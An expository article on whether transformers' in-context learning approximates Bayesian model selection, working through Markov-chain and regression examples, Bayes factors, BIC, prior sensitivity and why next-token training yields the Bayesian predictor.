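# Bayesian Occam's Razor in Transformer In-Context Learning

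## In-context learning and the choice between simple and complex explanations

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to adapt to a task using its prompt, with no change to its weights. The same few examples in a prompt can fit both a simple kind of rule and a more flexible kind that includes the simple one, and the two usually give different answers for the next case. The Bayesian Occam's razor is the standard way to choose between them in probability theory. It favours the simple kind when both fit about equally well, because the flexible kind spreads its probability over more possible data sets and so assigns less to the observed data. Several research groups have proposed that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, favour simple explanations in context because their training leads them to approximate this calculation.

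Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, used random sequences of symbols to pose the problem. In an order-1 Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. In an order-3 chain, they depend on the last three. An order-3 chain can produce any sequence that an order-1 chain can, because its probabilities may happen not to vary with the two older symbols. Suppose a transformer trained on both kinds of sequence receives a new one from an order-1 chain. Nothing in the sequence rules out an order-3 chain. What probabilities should the network give for the next symbol?

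### Next-token prediction and learning from the prompt

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in controlled experiments, bare symbols) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example "The Earth revolves around the", for which a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words much lower ones. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism scores the earlier positions for their relevance to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their vectors to the current vector. This lets the network use information from anywhere in the context, the sequence received so far, to predict the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens that do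 come next get higher probability.

A transformer's weights stay fixed after training, but its predictions still depend on the prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien". A large language model completes it with "dog". Some researchers use the term "in-context learning" only for prompts like this one, which consist of worked examples and a query. Others use it for any adaptation to patterns in the context. Only the wider sense covers the Markov-chain problem, because its prompts are unbroken streams of symbols with no marked inputs and answers.

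### Markov chains and n-gram statistics

For an alphabet of three letters, A, B and C, an order-1 chain has a table with three rows, one for each current letter. Each row lists the probabilities that A, B or C comes next. The row for B might read 0.4, 0.1, 0.5. A row must sum to one, so it has two free numbers, and the whole table has six. An order-3 chain needs a row for each of the 27 possible triples of letters, which makes 54 free numbers.

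A hypothesis is one completely filled table, which fully specifies a source of data. A task category is a set of hypotheses of one kind together with a probability distribution over them, for instance all order-1 tables, with every row drawn uniformly at random. In papers, it is also called a "hypothesis class" or just a "model". Two categories are nested when the complex one contains every hypothesis of the simple one. The order-3 category contains each order-1 chain as a table in which the nine rows for triples ending in the same letter are identical. But if all 27 rows are filled in at random, nine of them will essentially never be identical, so the order-3 category gives order-1 chains almost no probability.

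In these experiments the network never receives the table and has to work from the context. Consider this one:

A B C A B A C A B C B A B C A B

N-gram statistics measure how often each symbol followed earlier occurrences of the most recent symbols. Bigram statistics match only the last symbol, trigram statistics the last two, and tetragram statistics the last three. For the sixteen letters above, the statistics are as follows.

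| Statistics | Letters to match | Earlier occurrences | Next was A | Next was B | Next was C | Smoothed probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.375, 0.125, 0.500 |
| Trigram | A B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.286, 0.143, 0.571 |
| Tetragram | C A B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.400, 0.200, 0.400 |

The last column uses a rule that *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) derives for tables with uniformly random rows. The rule adds one to each count, then divides by the number of occurrences plus the number of symbols, so an outcome doesn't get probability zero just because it hasn't happened yet. Longer matches leave fewer observations per row. With sixteen letters, 18 of the 27 order-3 rows have no observations and six have only one, so tetragram estimates from a short context are mostly guesswork. But if the source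 really is an order-3 chain, bigram statistics can't capture its full dependence on earlier letters, however much data is available.

Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on order-1 chains with two or three symbols, drawing a new random table for every sequence. The networks' predictions were uniform at first, then followed the overall frequency of each symbol in the context, and finally matched the bigram statistics. Two attention layers are enough for this. In the first, each position copies in the identity of the previous token. In the second, the final position, which holds a B in the example, gives high scores to positions whose stored predecessor is also a B. The tokens at those positions are the ones that followed B, and averaging them yields the bigram frequencies.

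### Linear regression in the prompt

In the other standard test, each input is a list of numerical features, and its label is a weighted sum of them. The prompt contains several input-label pairs and then a new input without a label. The hypothesis is the weight vector, which stays the same within a prompt but changes between prompts.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on such prompts with 20 features, drawing both inputs and weights from a standard normal distribution. Its error stayed close to that of least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line or plane, which is optimal in this setting. With 40 examples in the prompt, the error, scaled by the number of features, was 0.0006. The transformer could not have achieved this by recalling a weight vector from training, because the best match among the roughly 32 million used in training would have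 left an error of around 0.2.

To get nested categories, Deora and colleagues draw half of the prompts from a simple category in which the second half of the weights are zero. A version with two features shows how both categories can fit a prompt equally well. The prompt gives the input (1, 2) with label 1. If only the first feature counts, its weight must be 1, and the input (2, 1) should get label 2. If both features count, infinitely many weight pairs fit. Least squares picks the shortest, (0.2, 0.4), which gives (2, 1) a label of 0.8. Adding a second example, (2, 1) with label 2, would break the tie, because only the weights 1 and 0 fit both examples. With d features, the tie lasts while the prompt holds at least d/2 examples but fewer than d.

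### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

Squared error does for numerical labels. For probabilities over symbols, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the possible next symbols v it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q measures the average loss in log probability from predicting with Q when the symbols come from P. It is zero when the distributions agree and infinite if Q gives zero probability to a symbol that has positive probability under P. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. A difference of one bit in log probability corresponds to a factor of two in probability.

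The divergence between the smoothed bigram and tetragram predictions in the table is 0.029 nats, or 0.041 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.031 nats. The measure is not symmetric, so comparing values across papers requires checking which distribution comes first.

### Bayes' rule for categories

Bayes' rule compares the tied categories by computing each one's posterior, which is its probability given the observed context. The rule multiplies the category's prior probability, here its share of the training sequences, by its model evidence, which is the probability of the context averaged over all the category's hypotheses. It then rescales the products so that they sum to one.

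With equal priors, uniformly random table rows and uniformly random starting letters, the order-1 category gives the sixteen-letter string about 6.7 times the probability that the order-3 category does, so its posterior is 0.87. Bayesian model averaging keeps both categories and weights each one's prediction by its posterior, which puts the probability of C at 0.487, between the bigram value of 0.5 and the tetragram value of 0.4.

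Two inferences take place at once here: which table produced the sequence, given the order of the chain, and what that order is. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) link each inference to a view of transformers. On the "simulator" view, a transformer tracks the possibilities within one fixed category, while on the "scientist" view it also selects among categories. They consider the simulator view well supported by earlier experiments but think the scientist view lacks comparably exact tests. A network could do the first inference well and the second badly if, for example, it learned only tetragram statistics, which are enough to estimate order-3 tables well.

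### Where the idea came from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the Bayesian reading of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with being the first to do so. They assumed that a hidden concept lies behind each training document. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that infers this pattern can continue the text better. A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then end with "Marie Curie was". The examples share a concept, and the model's prediction averages over all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt, which makes "Polish" the most likely continuation.

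Xie and colleagues worked this out for concepts that are hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved chain generates the visible tokens. A prompt of disconnected examples looks unlike any training document, but they proved that the most probable answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format loses. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. It also compares only individual concepts, with no category of concepts nested inside another.

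*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) shows that the next-token training loss is equivalent to prequential coding, a data-compression method, and that lowering it jointly reduces prediction error and the complexity of the model the network implicitly forms from the context. While that argument concerns training as a whole, Deora and colleagues (June 2025, later at that year's Conference on Language Modeling, COLM) studied the narrower case in which one explicitly defined category contains another and the data come from the smaller one. They report that transformers trained on both categories then follow the simpler statistics, and they explain this result by the category posterior.

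### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that transformers apply a Bayesian Occam's razor can mean at least three things. The weakest is that their predictions favour the simple category when the simple and complex categories both fit. One can test this just by checking which category's answer the output is closer to.

A stronger claim is that the predictions match the Bayesian ones numerically. The two-feature regression problem can distinguish this from merely favouring the simple category. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution and the categories start out equally probable, the single pair in the prompt gives the simple category a posterior of only 0.60, and the Bayesian prediction for the new input is 1.52. A network that answers 2 also favours the simple category, but more strongly than the Bayesian prediction does. The same test would be nearly useless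 in the sixteen-letter example, because the pure bigram prediction differs from the Bayesian mixture by less than 0.001 bits. The test is informative when neither category dominates the posterior and their predictions differ sharply. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, make this comparison systematically. They compute the Bayesian predictor for a known family of sources and report, in bits per token, how much worse the transformer does. They also point out that earlier theory does not guarantee that a trained network reaches the Bayesian optimum. Deora and colleagues assume in their derivation that it does.

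The strongest claim is that the network computes a category posterior somewhere in its layers and uses it to weight the two kinds of prediction. Matching outputs cannot establish this, since a network might learn to map counts directly to probabilities without computing any single quantity that serves as a posterior. Dalal and colleagues report an "implicit class posterior", but they obtain it by solving backwards from the output probabilities, so it is evidence about the network's predictions rather than its internal computation. To locate the computation, researchers have to read the network's internal activity and intervene on it. Deora and colleagues leave this open, and ask in their conclusion which circuit components carry out the selection.

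## How model evidence favours the simpler category

For the sixteen-letter string in the previous section, the order-1 category had 6.7 times the model evidence of the order-3 category, although both had the same prior probability. A binary example, small enough to work by hand, shows what causes such an advantage and when it disappears.

### Evidence, Bayes factor and posterior

Write D for the observed data, M for a task category and p(h | M) for its prior distribution over hypotheses h. In symbols, model evidence is

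$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid h)\, p(h \mid M)\, dh.$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two categories' evidence, and it converts prior odds into posterior odds:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} \times \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)}.$$

If the prior odds are even and the Bayes factor is B, the category posterior of M₁ is B/(1 + B). On the rough scale in *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), a factor below 3 is hardly worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything higher is very strong.

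These formulas penalize complexity without an explicit term for it, because a category's evidence must sum to one over all possible data sets. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, illustrated this with two curves over the space of possible data sets, tall and narrow for the simple category and low and wide for the flexible one. Where the narrow curve covers the observed data, the simple category has more evidence and is more probable even with equal priors. Elsewhere, the flexible category has more evidence. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, later computed such curves for a toy problem.

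The same reasoning applies to scientific theories. Early in the twentieth century, astronomers could explain the irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law. General relativity fit the observed orbit and could not have accounted for other possible orbits. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) cite a 1991 calculation by Jefferys and Berger in which relativity has much higher evidence than its rivals for this reason.

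### A coin against a chain

One example is a binary sequence of 21 symbols, where the first is given and the other 20 must be predicted. Of those 20, ten are zeros and ten are ones, and ten follow a zero and ten follow a one. The simple category is a coin of unknown bias, which gives a one with the same probability p every time. The flexible category is an order-1 chain with two unknown probabilities, those of switching after a zero and after a one. Every coin is also a chain, so the categories are nested. All three unknown probabilities have uniform priors between 0 and 1.

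Averaging over a uniform probability uses a standard integral:

$$\int_0^1 p^a (1-p)^b\, dp = \frac{a!\, b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

For the coin, a and b are both 10, and the order of the symbols makes no difference. For the chain, suppose the sequence switches s times in 10 after each symbol. The two switch probabilities are independent, so the chain's evidence is a product of two identical integrals:

$$p(D \mid \text{coin}) = \frac{10!\,10!}{21!} = \frac{1}{3{,}879{,}876}, \qquad p(D \mid \text{chain}) = \left(\frac{s!\,(10-s)!}{11!}\right)^2.$$

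| Switches after each symbol | Best chain's probability for the data, relative to the best coin's | Chain's evidence (coin's: 2.58 × 10⁻⁷) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 | 1.00 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.98 to 1 for the coin |
| 6 in 10 | 1.50 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.38 to 1 for the coin |
| 7 in 10 | 5.18 | 5.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.23 to 1 for the chain |
| 10 in 10 | 1,048,576 | 8.26 × 10⁻³ | about 32,000 to 1 for the chain |

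In the first row, the best-fitting chain is a fair coin, so the two categories' best fits are equally good. The coin's advantage comes entirely from averaging over parameter values. Its average probability for the data is 27% of its maximum, while the chain's is only 14%, because a chain fits well only when two parameters are near one half instead of one, and most pairs of values are not.

In the second row, the best chain fits 1.5 times as well as the best coin, yet the evidence still favours the coin. A real tendency to switch 60% of the time would look just like this after 20 predictions, and a Bayesian predictor would mostly disregard that tendency. If the sequence keeps switching at exactly 60%, the evidence for the two categories is equal after 60 predictions and favours the chain by 9.4 to 1 after 200. At a switching rate of 55%, it takes about 420 predictions for the evidence to become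 equal.

Whether disregarding weak structure is a mistake depends on where the sequences come from. Suppose half of them come from coins and half from chains, with all biases drawn uniformly. Then 58% of the sequences with the counts in the second row come from coins, and a predictor that favoured the chain would do worse on average. More generally, MacKay states that when data are drawn from one category, that category has higher expected log evidence than any different category. Individual sources can still be exceptions. MacKay attributes an apparent counterexample to parameter values that were untypical of the prior, which can bias the comparison against the true category until more data arrive. A chain that switches 60% of the time after both symbols is untypical in this way, because most chains drawn uniformly have at least one switch probability further from one half than that.

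### Evidence as a running prediction score

The chain rule of probability splits the evidence into a product of one-step predictions. In logarithms, it becomes a sum:

$$\log p(D \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid d_1, \ldots, d_{i-1}, M).$$

Each term is the log probability that the category assigns to the next symbol given the earlier ones. With uniform priors, these predictions follow the add-one rule from the previous section. When the sequence switches every time, the chain assigns probability 1/2 to the first switch after a zero, 2/3 to the second, 3/4 to the third, and so on up to 10/11. The product is 1/11. The switches after a one contribute another factor of 1/11, which gives the 1/121 (8.26 × 10⁻³) in the table's last row.

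This form shows that a flexible category falls behind in its early predictions. Each of the chain's two probabilities has only about half the observations to learn from, so the chain at first predicts less well than the coin. With switching at 60%, the evidence favours the coin by about 1.30 to 1 after 10 predictions, 1.38 after 20, 1.33 after 30 and 1.24 after 40. The chain predicts the next symbol better from about the twentieth prediction onwards, but it needs another forty predictions to make up its early losses.

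Kass and Raftery point out that the log Bayes factor is the difference between two prediction scores, so interpreting it this way doesn't require either category to be true. Next-token training of transformers uses the same logarithmic score, applied to the network's predictions.

### The Bayesian information criterion

For most categories the integral has no simple formula, but with plenty of data the size of the penalty becomes predictable. Near the best-fitting hypothesis, the log probability of the data is approximately a downward parabola, so the probability itself has a bell-shaped peak. The integral is then roughly the peak's height times its width. MacKay writes this as

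$$\text{evidence} \approx \text{best fit} \times \text{Occam factor},$$

where the Occam factor, for a single parameter with a uniform prior, is the width of the peak divided by the width of the prior. It measures how much of the category's initial range remains plausible after the data.

With n observations, the peak's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for each parameter. For k free parameters, its volume therefore shrinks in proportion to n to the power −k/2. Taking logarithms and dropping everything that does not grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

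$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{h}) - \frac{k}{2} \log n,$$

where ĥ is the best-fitting hypothesis. The running score leads to the same charge. Estimating one probability from t observations costs on average about 1/(2t) nats on the next prediction, and these costs add up to about half the log of n.

In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) derived the rule for independent observations from a broad class of distributions and showed that the dropped terms stay bounded as n grows. Schwarz gave the order of a Markov chain as a typical example of what the rule could be used to choose. Akaike's earlier criterion applies a penalty of one unit per parameter regardless of sample size, so BIC is stricter once there are at least eight observations.

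The bounded terms that BIC omits can still matter. In the coin example with five switches in ten, BIC penalises the chain's extra parameter by half the log of 20, or 1.50 nats. It therefore favours the coin by 4.5 to 1, while the exact ratio is 1.98 to 1. For balanced switching, BIC's ratio approaches about 2.5 times the exact one as the sequence grows. Kass and Raftery confirm that BIC generally misses the exact Bayes factor by a constant factor even in very large samples. They still find it a reasonable guide there, since the log Bayes factor usually becomes much larger than the error.

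Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of n, which *Prior based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) lists among the criterion's problems. Only 10 of the 20 predictions carry information about each of the chain's two switch probabilities. Setting n to 10 for those parameters and 20 for the coin's bias gives 2.2 to 1, much closer to the exact answer.

### Sensitivity to the prior

BIC leaves out the prior distribution over hypotheses, but exact evidence can depend on it heavily. Suppose a researcher takes 100 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0.3. The simple category fixes the true mean at zero. The flexible category draws it from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of the simple category is

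$$B = \sqrt{1 + n\tau^2}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2} \cdot \frac{n\tau^2}{1 + n\tau^2}\right),$$

where z is the distance of the average from zero in standard errors, here 3. With τ = 1, the evidence favours the flexible category by 8.6 to 1. With τ = 10, it favours the simple category by 1.1 to 1, and with τ = 100 by 11 to 1. Meanwhile the flexible category's estimate of the mean barely moves, from 0.297 to 0.300. The prior's width has almost no effect on what the flexible category learns but decides whether it is preferred at all.

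Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox, after a 1957 comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley. Lindley's own paradox concerns sample size. If τ stays at 1 and z stays at 3, a million measurements also produce odds of 11 to 1 for the simple category, although a conventional significance test rejects it just as firmly as before. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) explains that, for almost any prior, the Bayes factor for the simple category grows without limit as the sample grows and z stays fixed.

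One response is that a very wide prior describes ignorance poorly. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that Bartlett's result is paradoxical only for someone who believes such a prior describes it well. On this view, a prior with τ = 100 makes the definite and odd prediction that the mean will probably be dozens of units from zero, and an average of 0.3 counts against it. The practical difficulty remains when nobody knows what width is reasonable. *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison* (O'Hagan, 1995) discusses partial Bayes factors as a remedy. These use some of the data to make a vague prior more definite and the rest to compare the categories.

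This difficulty mostly disappears in controlled experiments with transformers, because researchers set the prior when they choose how to draw the transition tables or regression weights. That distribution determines the evidence. Changing the distribution changes the correct answer, so a network's preference for the simple category can be judged only against the distribution used in training. Nobody can write down the corresponding prior for a language model trained on natural text.

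### Parameter counts and description lengths

The coin has one free parameter and the chain has two, so in the example above the category with fewer parameters also makes more concentrated predictions. But a category with more parameters can sometimes make the more concentrated predictions. This happens if the coin keeps its uniform prior while each of the chain's switch probabilities is given the posterior that a uniform prior yields after nine switches and nine non-switches, which is concentrated around one half. With five switches in ten, the evidence then favours the chain by 2.4 to 1, even though the chain has more parameters and the data contain no order-1 structure. This is because the chain now assigns most of its probability to sequences with a roughly even mix of zeros and ones, while the coin spreads its probability over very lopsided sequences as well.

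MacKay found a similar effect when fitting curves to noisy data. Adding terms to a polynomial eventually lowered the evidence. But in another family of models, which built curves from evenly spaced bumps of fixed width, adding more bumps did not keep increasing the penalty. The width of the bumps already limited how quickly a curve could vary, so extra bumps did not let the model make significantly different predictions. MacKay also notes that the Occam factor does not depend on how much computation a model needs.

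Parameter counts can mislead in the other direction too. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α. When used to sort points into two classes, these curves have infinite capacity in the sense of statistical learning theory, because a suitable α can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

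Description length is also different from evidence, because a hypothesis can have high evidence and still take many symbols to state. MacKay, crediting E. T. Jaynes, gives the example of the "Sure Thing", the hypothesis that the data will be exactly the sequence that occurred. Its evidence is 1, the highest possible, but stating it takes as many symbols as the data themselves. MacKay answers that it belongs to a huge class of similar hypotheses, which must share their prior probability. For 20 binary predictions there are 1,048,576 of them. If they share the prior equally, together they give every sequence the same probability as a fair coin would, so a category with a million hypotheses makes the same predictions as a single hypothesis with no free parameters. However, evidence sometimes does need help from priors on categories. If someone proposed one Sure Thing alone after seeing the data,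 it would have the highest posterior probability unless its prior were tiny.

### Evidence as a guide to generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues object to using evidence to choose the model that will best predict new data. Evidence scores all of a category's predictions, including the first, made before it is fitted to any data, whereas someone choosing a trained model cares about its predictions on new data. A category that predicts poorly at first but improves quickly with more data may be the better choice despite its lower evidence.

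They demonstrate this with curves made of sine and cosine waves. The true curve uses nine frequencies, with coefficients that tend to shrink as the frequency rises. They compare a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency model, giving every coefficient in both a standard normal prior. With 100 noisy observations, the log evidence is 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although the latter fits the true curve much better. Once there are more than about 50 observations, the nine-frequency model predicts new points better, but the evidence is higher for the three-frequency model until there are 297. As in the coin and chain example, the category with the higher evidence is the worse predictor for a time, but here that period is longer.

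They propose conditional evidence as a remedy, which leaves out the early terms of the running score. When they score only the predictions made after the first 85 points, the nine-frequency model leads by 28.9 to 11.45. They call this a partial remedy because a researcher who searches through enough models can still overfit the remaining points.

Their image-recognition experiments compare 25 network architectures. With a narrow prior on the weights, approximate evidence rises with test accuracy. With wide priors the relationship turns negative, though accuracy hardly changes. This is partly due to the approximation, which uses only a single peak and heavily penalises large parameter counts. The result is therefore weaker evidence against exact Bayesian comparison than the wave example is.

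MacKay had been more optimistic. The abstract of *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) reports a good correlation between evidence and generalisation for models well matched to the problem. Its companion paper, *Bayesian Interpolation*, lists five reasons why the two might disagree. The one MacKay finds most interesting is that all the models under comparison may rest on poor assumptions, in which case a disagreement is a reason to look for a better prior. The wave example fits this diagnosis. When Lotfi and colleagues give the nine-frequency model a prior under which the coefficients shrink as the true ones do, it predicts well with both small and large samples, and it has higher evidence than the version with the unsuitable prior.

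For in-context learning, the objection therefore matters most when the test data differ from the training data. If every context comes from the stated mixture of categories, averaging the categories by their posteriors gives the lowest expected log loss at every length, though not necessarily for each particular source. A network that averaged correctly over coins and uniformly drawn chains would still underuse the pattern in a 60% switcher between the twentieth and sixtieth predictions. A test using only such sequences would make the network appear to favour simplicity too strongly, even though its predictions were optimal for its training distribution.

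### Whether the name "Occam's razor" is justified

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different doubt, about what the name "Occam's razor" implies. Large neural networks can predict well even after fitting their training data perfectly. Researchers often explain this by saying that training favours simple functions, such as smooth ones or ones with short descriptions, and present this as Occam's razor. Classical learning theory has a theorem behind its version of the razor. If a class of functions has limited capacity, performance on a large enough training sample is probably close to performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, and they note that the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like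 an established rule of method.

This criticism only partly applies to the Bayesian calculation, which compares whole categories. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves count Bayesian model comparison among the methods that trade fit against simplicity in the classical way. The result also does not depend on notation. Describing the chain by its log odds of switching instead of its switch probabilities gives the same evidence, as long as the distribution over chains stays the same. But a uniform prior on the probabilities is not uniform on the log odds, so notation can still affect the result by influencing the choice of prior.

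The calculation cannot justify expecting simple sources. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify this expectation. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they think requires too much metaphysics and explains too little. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns to find. A more modest option is to defend the assumption of simple sources separately for each field of application. This is easy to do for experiments with artificial sequences, because the researchers draw a known share of the sequences from the simple category.

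## Why next-token training can produce Bayesian selection

Next-token training only adjusts the network to give higher probability to the tokens that come next, with no explicit preference for simple categories. But when every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn source, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian one, which weights each category by its posterior probability. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this general result to explain why networks with memory, trained on many related tasks, behave as if they had a probabilistic model of those tasks.

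### The predictor with the lowest expected loss

Each training sequence comes from three random draws, first a category M with probability π(M), then a hypothesis h from M, and finally the tokens from h. The network receives only the tokens. Let x be the context and B(v | x) the probability that the next token is v, given x alone. In a very large training set, B(v | x) is the share of sequences starting with x that continue with v.

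Let Q(v | x) be the network's prediction. It can depend on x but not on the hidden M and h, so after x its expected log loss is the average of −log Q(v | x), with each v weighted by B(v | x). Adding and subtracting log B splits this loss in two:

$$-\sum_v B(v \mid x) \log Q(v \mid x) = -\sum_v B(v \mid x) \log B(v \mid x) + \sum_v B(v \mid x) \log \frac{B(v \mid x)}{Q(v \mid x)}.$$

The first part is the loss of B itself, which no change to the network can alter. The second is the KL divergence D(B‖Q). Averaging over contexts as they occur in training gives

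$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of } Q] = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss of } B] + \mathbb{E}[D(B \,\|\, Q)].$$

The divergence cannot be negative, because log u is at most u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = Q/B gives

$$-D(B \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v B \log \frac{Q}{B} \le \sum_v B \left(\frac{Q}{B} - 1\right) \le 0.$$

Q therefore reaches the minimum only if it agrees with B in every context that training can produce. Feder and Urbanke state the identity separately for each position in a sequence. They note that the divergence measures how much further a network's training loss could fall, and that it can be measured without knowing which source produced each sequence. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for whole sequences, which sums the losses at all positions.

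The coins and chains from the previous section provide a small example. Half of the training sequences come from each category, all unknown probabilities have uniform priors, and the first symbol is again given. After 0 1 0 1 0, the coin category has evidence 1/30 and the chain category has evidence 1/9, so the chain's posterior is 10/13. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2 under the coin category and 3/4 under the chain category. Averaging these with the posteriors as weights gives 9/13, or about 0.692. The table shows the loss for other predictions in this context.

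| Network's probability of a 1 | Weight on the chain that this implies | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 0.630 | 0.52 | 0.009 |
| 0.692 | 0.77 (the true posterior) | 0 |
| 0.750 | 1 | 0.008 |

Regression experiments use squared error, which splits in a similar way. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the expected error into a "Bayes gap" and the posterior variance. The gap is the squared distance between the network's answer and the posterior mean, and the variance is uncertainty that no network can remove. In the two-feature problem from the first section, the posterior mean is 1.52 and the posterior variance is 1.07. Answering with the simple category's prediction of 2 adds 0.23 to the expected error, and answering with the complex category's prediction of 0.8 adds 0.52.

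### Averaging that can look like selection

For a mixture of categories, the optimal predictor has the form

$$B(v \mid x) = \sum_M p(M \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, M), \qquad p(M \mid x) = \frac{\pi(M)\, p(x \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} \pi(M')\, p(x \mid M')}.$$

Here p(v | x, M) is the best prediction within category M, and p(M | x) is the category posterior. The prior π(M) is the category's share of the training sequences, so nobody has to supply it separately. If coins made up 90% of the training sequences instead of half, the chain's posterior after 0 1 0 1 0 would fall from 0.77 to 0.27, and the best probability for a 1 would fall from 0.692 to 0.568. A longer context can outweigh this prior. After six alternations the two categories would be almost equally probable, and after ten the chain would be 8.6 times as probable as the coin.

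The formula always averages over the categories, so it appears to pick one only when that category's posterior is close to 1. After twenty alternations with equal shares, for example, the odds are about 32,000 to 1. Deora and colleagues use the formula to argue that with a long enough context, one category's weight approaches 1 and the output approaches that category's statistics. In shorter contexts, a network that always followed the more probable category would have a higher expected loss than one that averaged.

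An optimal predictor cannot always identify the category that produced a sequence, even if the sequence is endless. Feder and Urbanke analyse a mixture that includes two families of 64-symbol chains. In one family, all rows of the transition table favour the same symbols, and in the other they share no such preference. Apart from some special cases, either family could have produced any table with positive entries, so an endless sequence would reveal the table but not the family. The predictor can distinguish nested chains of different orders, because a randomly drawn order-3 table essentially never has the repeated rows of an order-1 chain.

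Averaging over two equally common categories also adds at most one bit to the total loss of a predictor given the correct category, however long the sequence. This is because the mixture gives any sequence at least π(M) times the probability that category M gives it. Always using the simple category would add far more loss on data from the complex one, because the extra loss would continue at every token. Always using the complex category on simple data adds less. The extra loss per token shrinks as the estimates improve, though the total keeps growing with the logarithm of the length. Training to reduce loss therefore favors a network that distinguishes the categories.

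### What the argument assumes

The argument requires a new source for each training sequence because the expected loss is taken over the distribution that generates those sequences. If training reuses a limited set of transition tables, the optimal predictor averages over only those tables and may handle a new one differently. Training must also include both categories. If it includes no order-1 chains, that category has prior probability zero, and no context can raise its posterior.

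The network must be able to represent the optimal predictor, and training must find it. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, call these conditions realizability and convergence. They also prove that a predictor without memory generally cannot represent the optimal predictor, because the posterior weights depend on the whole history. Attention gives transformers access to that history, but using it optimally can take a lot of computation. In one problem Feder and Urbanke studied, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, and the exact Bayesian prediction sums over 259,459,200 possible codes. A transformer can match that prediction only by finding an approximation that takes less computation.

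Ambiguous contexts may be especially hard for transformers. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, tested transformers on sequences with computable Bayesian answers and found that models of various sizes performed poorly when many explanations remained possible. This is a reason for caution, because category selection matters most in ambiguous contexts. However, weighing two categories requires only two evidence values, which takes much less computation than averaging over a huge number of unrelated explanations.

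With limited training data, even a capable network will miss the optimum by some amount. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the expected Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that averages its examples with equal attention. For N training prompts with p examples each, and a network with m learned features, the gap is at most of order

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of values in one example, including its label, and α measures smoothness. More features improve the approximation but require more data to fit. The bound applies to the weights with the lowest training loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds them.

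Finally, the test data must come from the training distribution. Contexts that never occur in training contribute nothing to the loss, so the identity does not constrain predictions for them. Even within the training distribution, the Bayesian predictor is best only on average. Feder and Urbanke note that when a test fixes some properties of the source, a transformer can have a lower loss than the Bayesian predictor. A lower loss on one chosen source therefore does not prove that the transformer predicts better on average.

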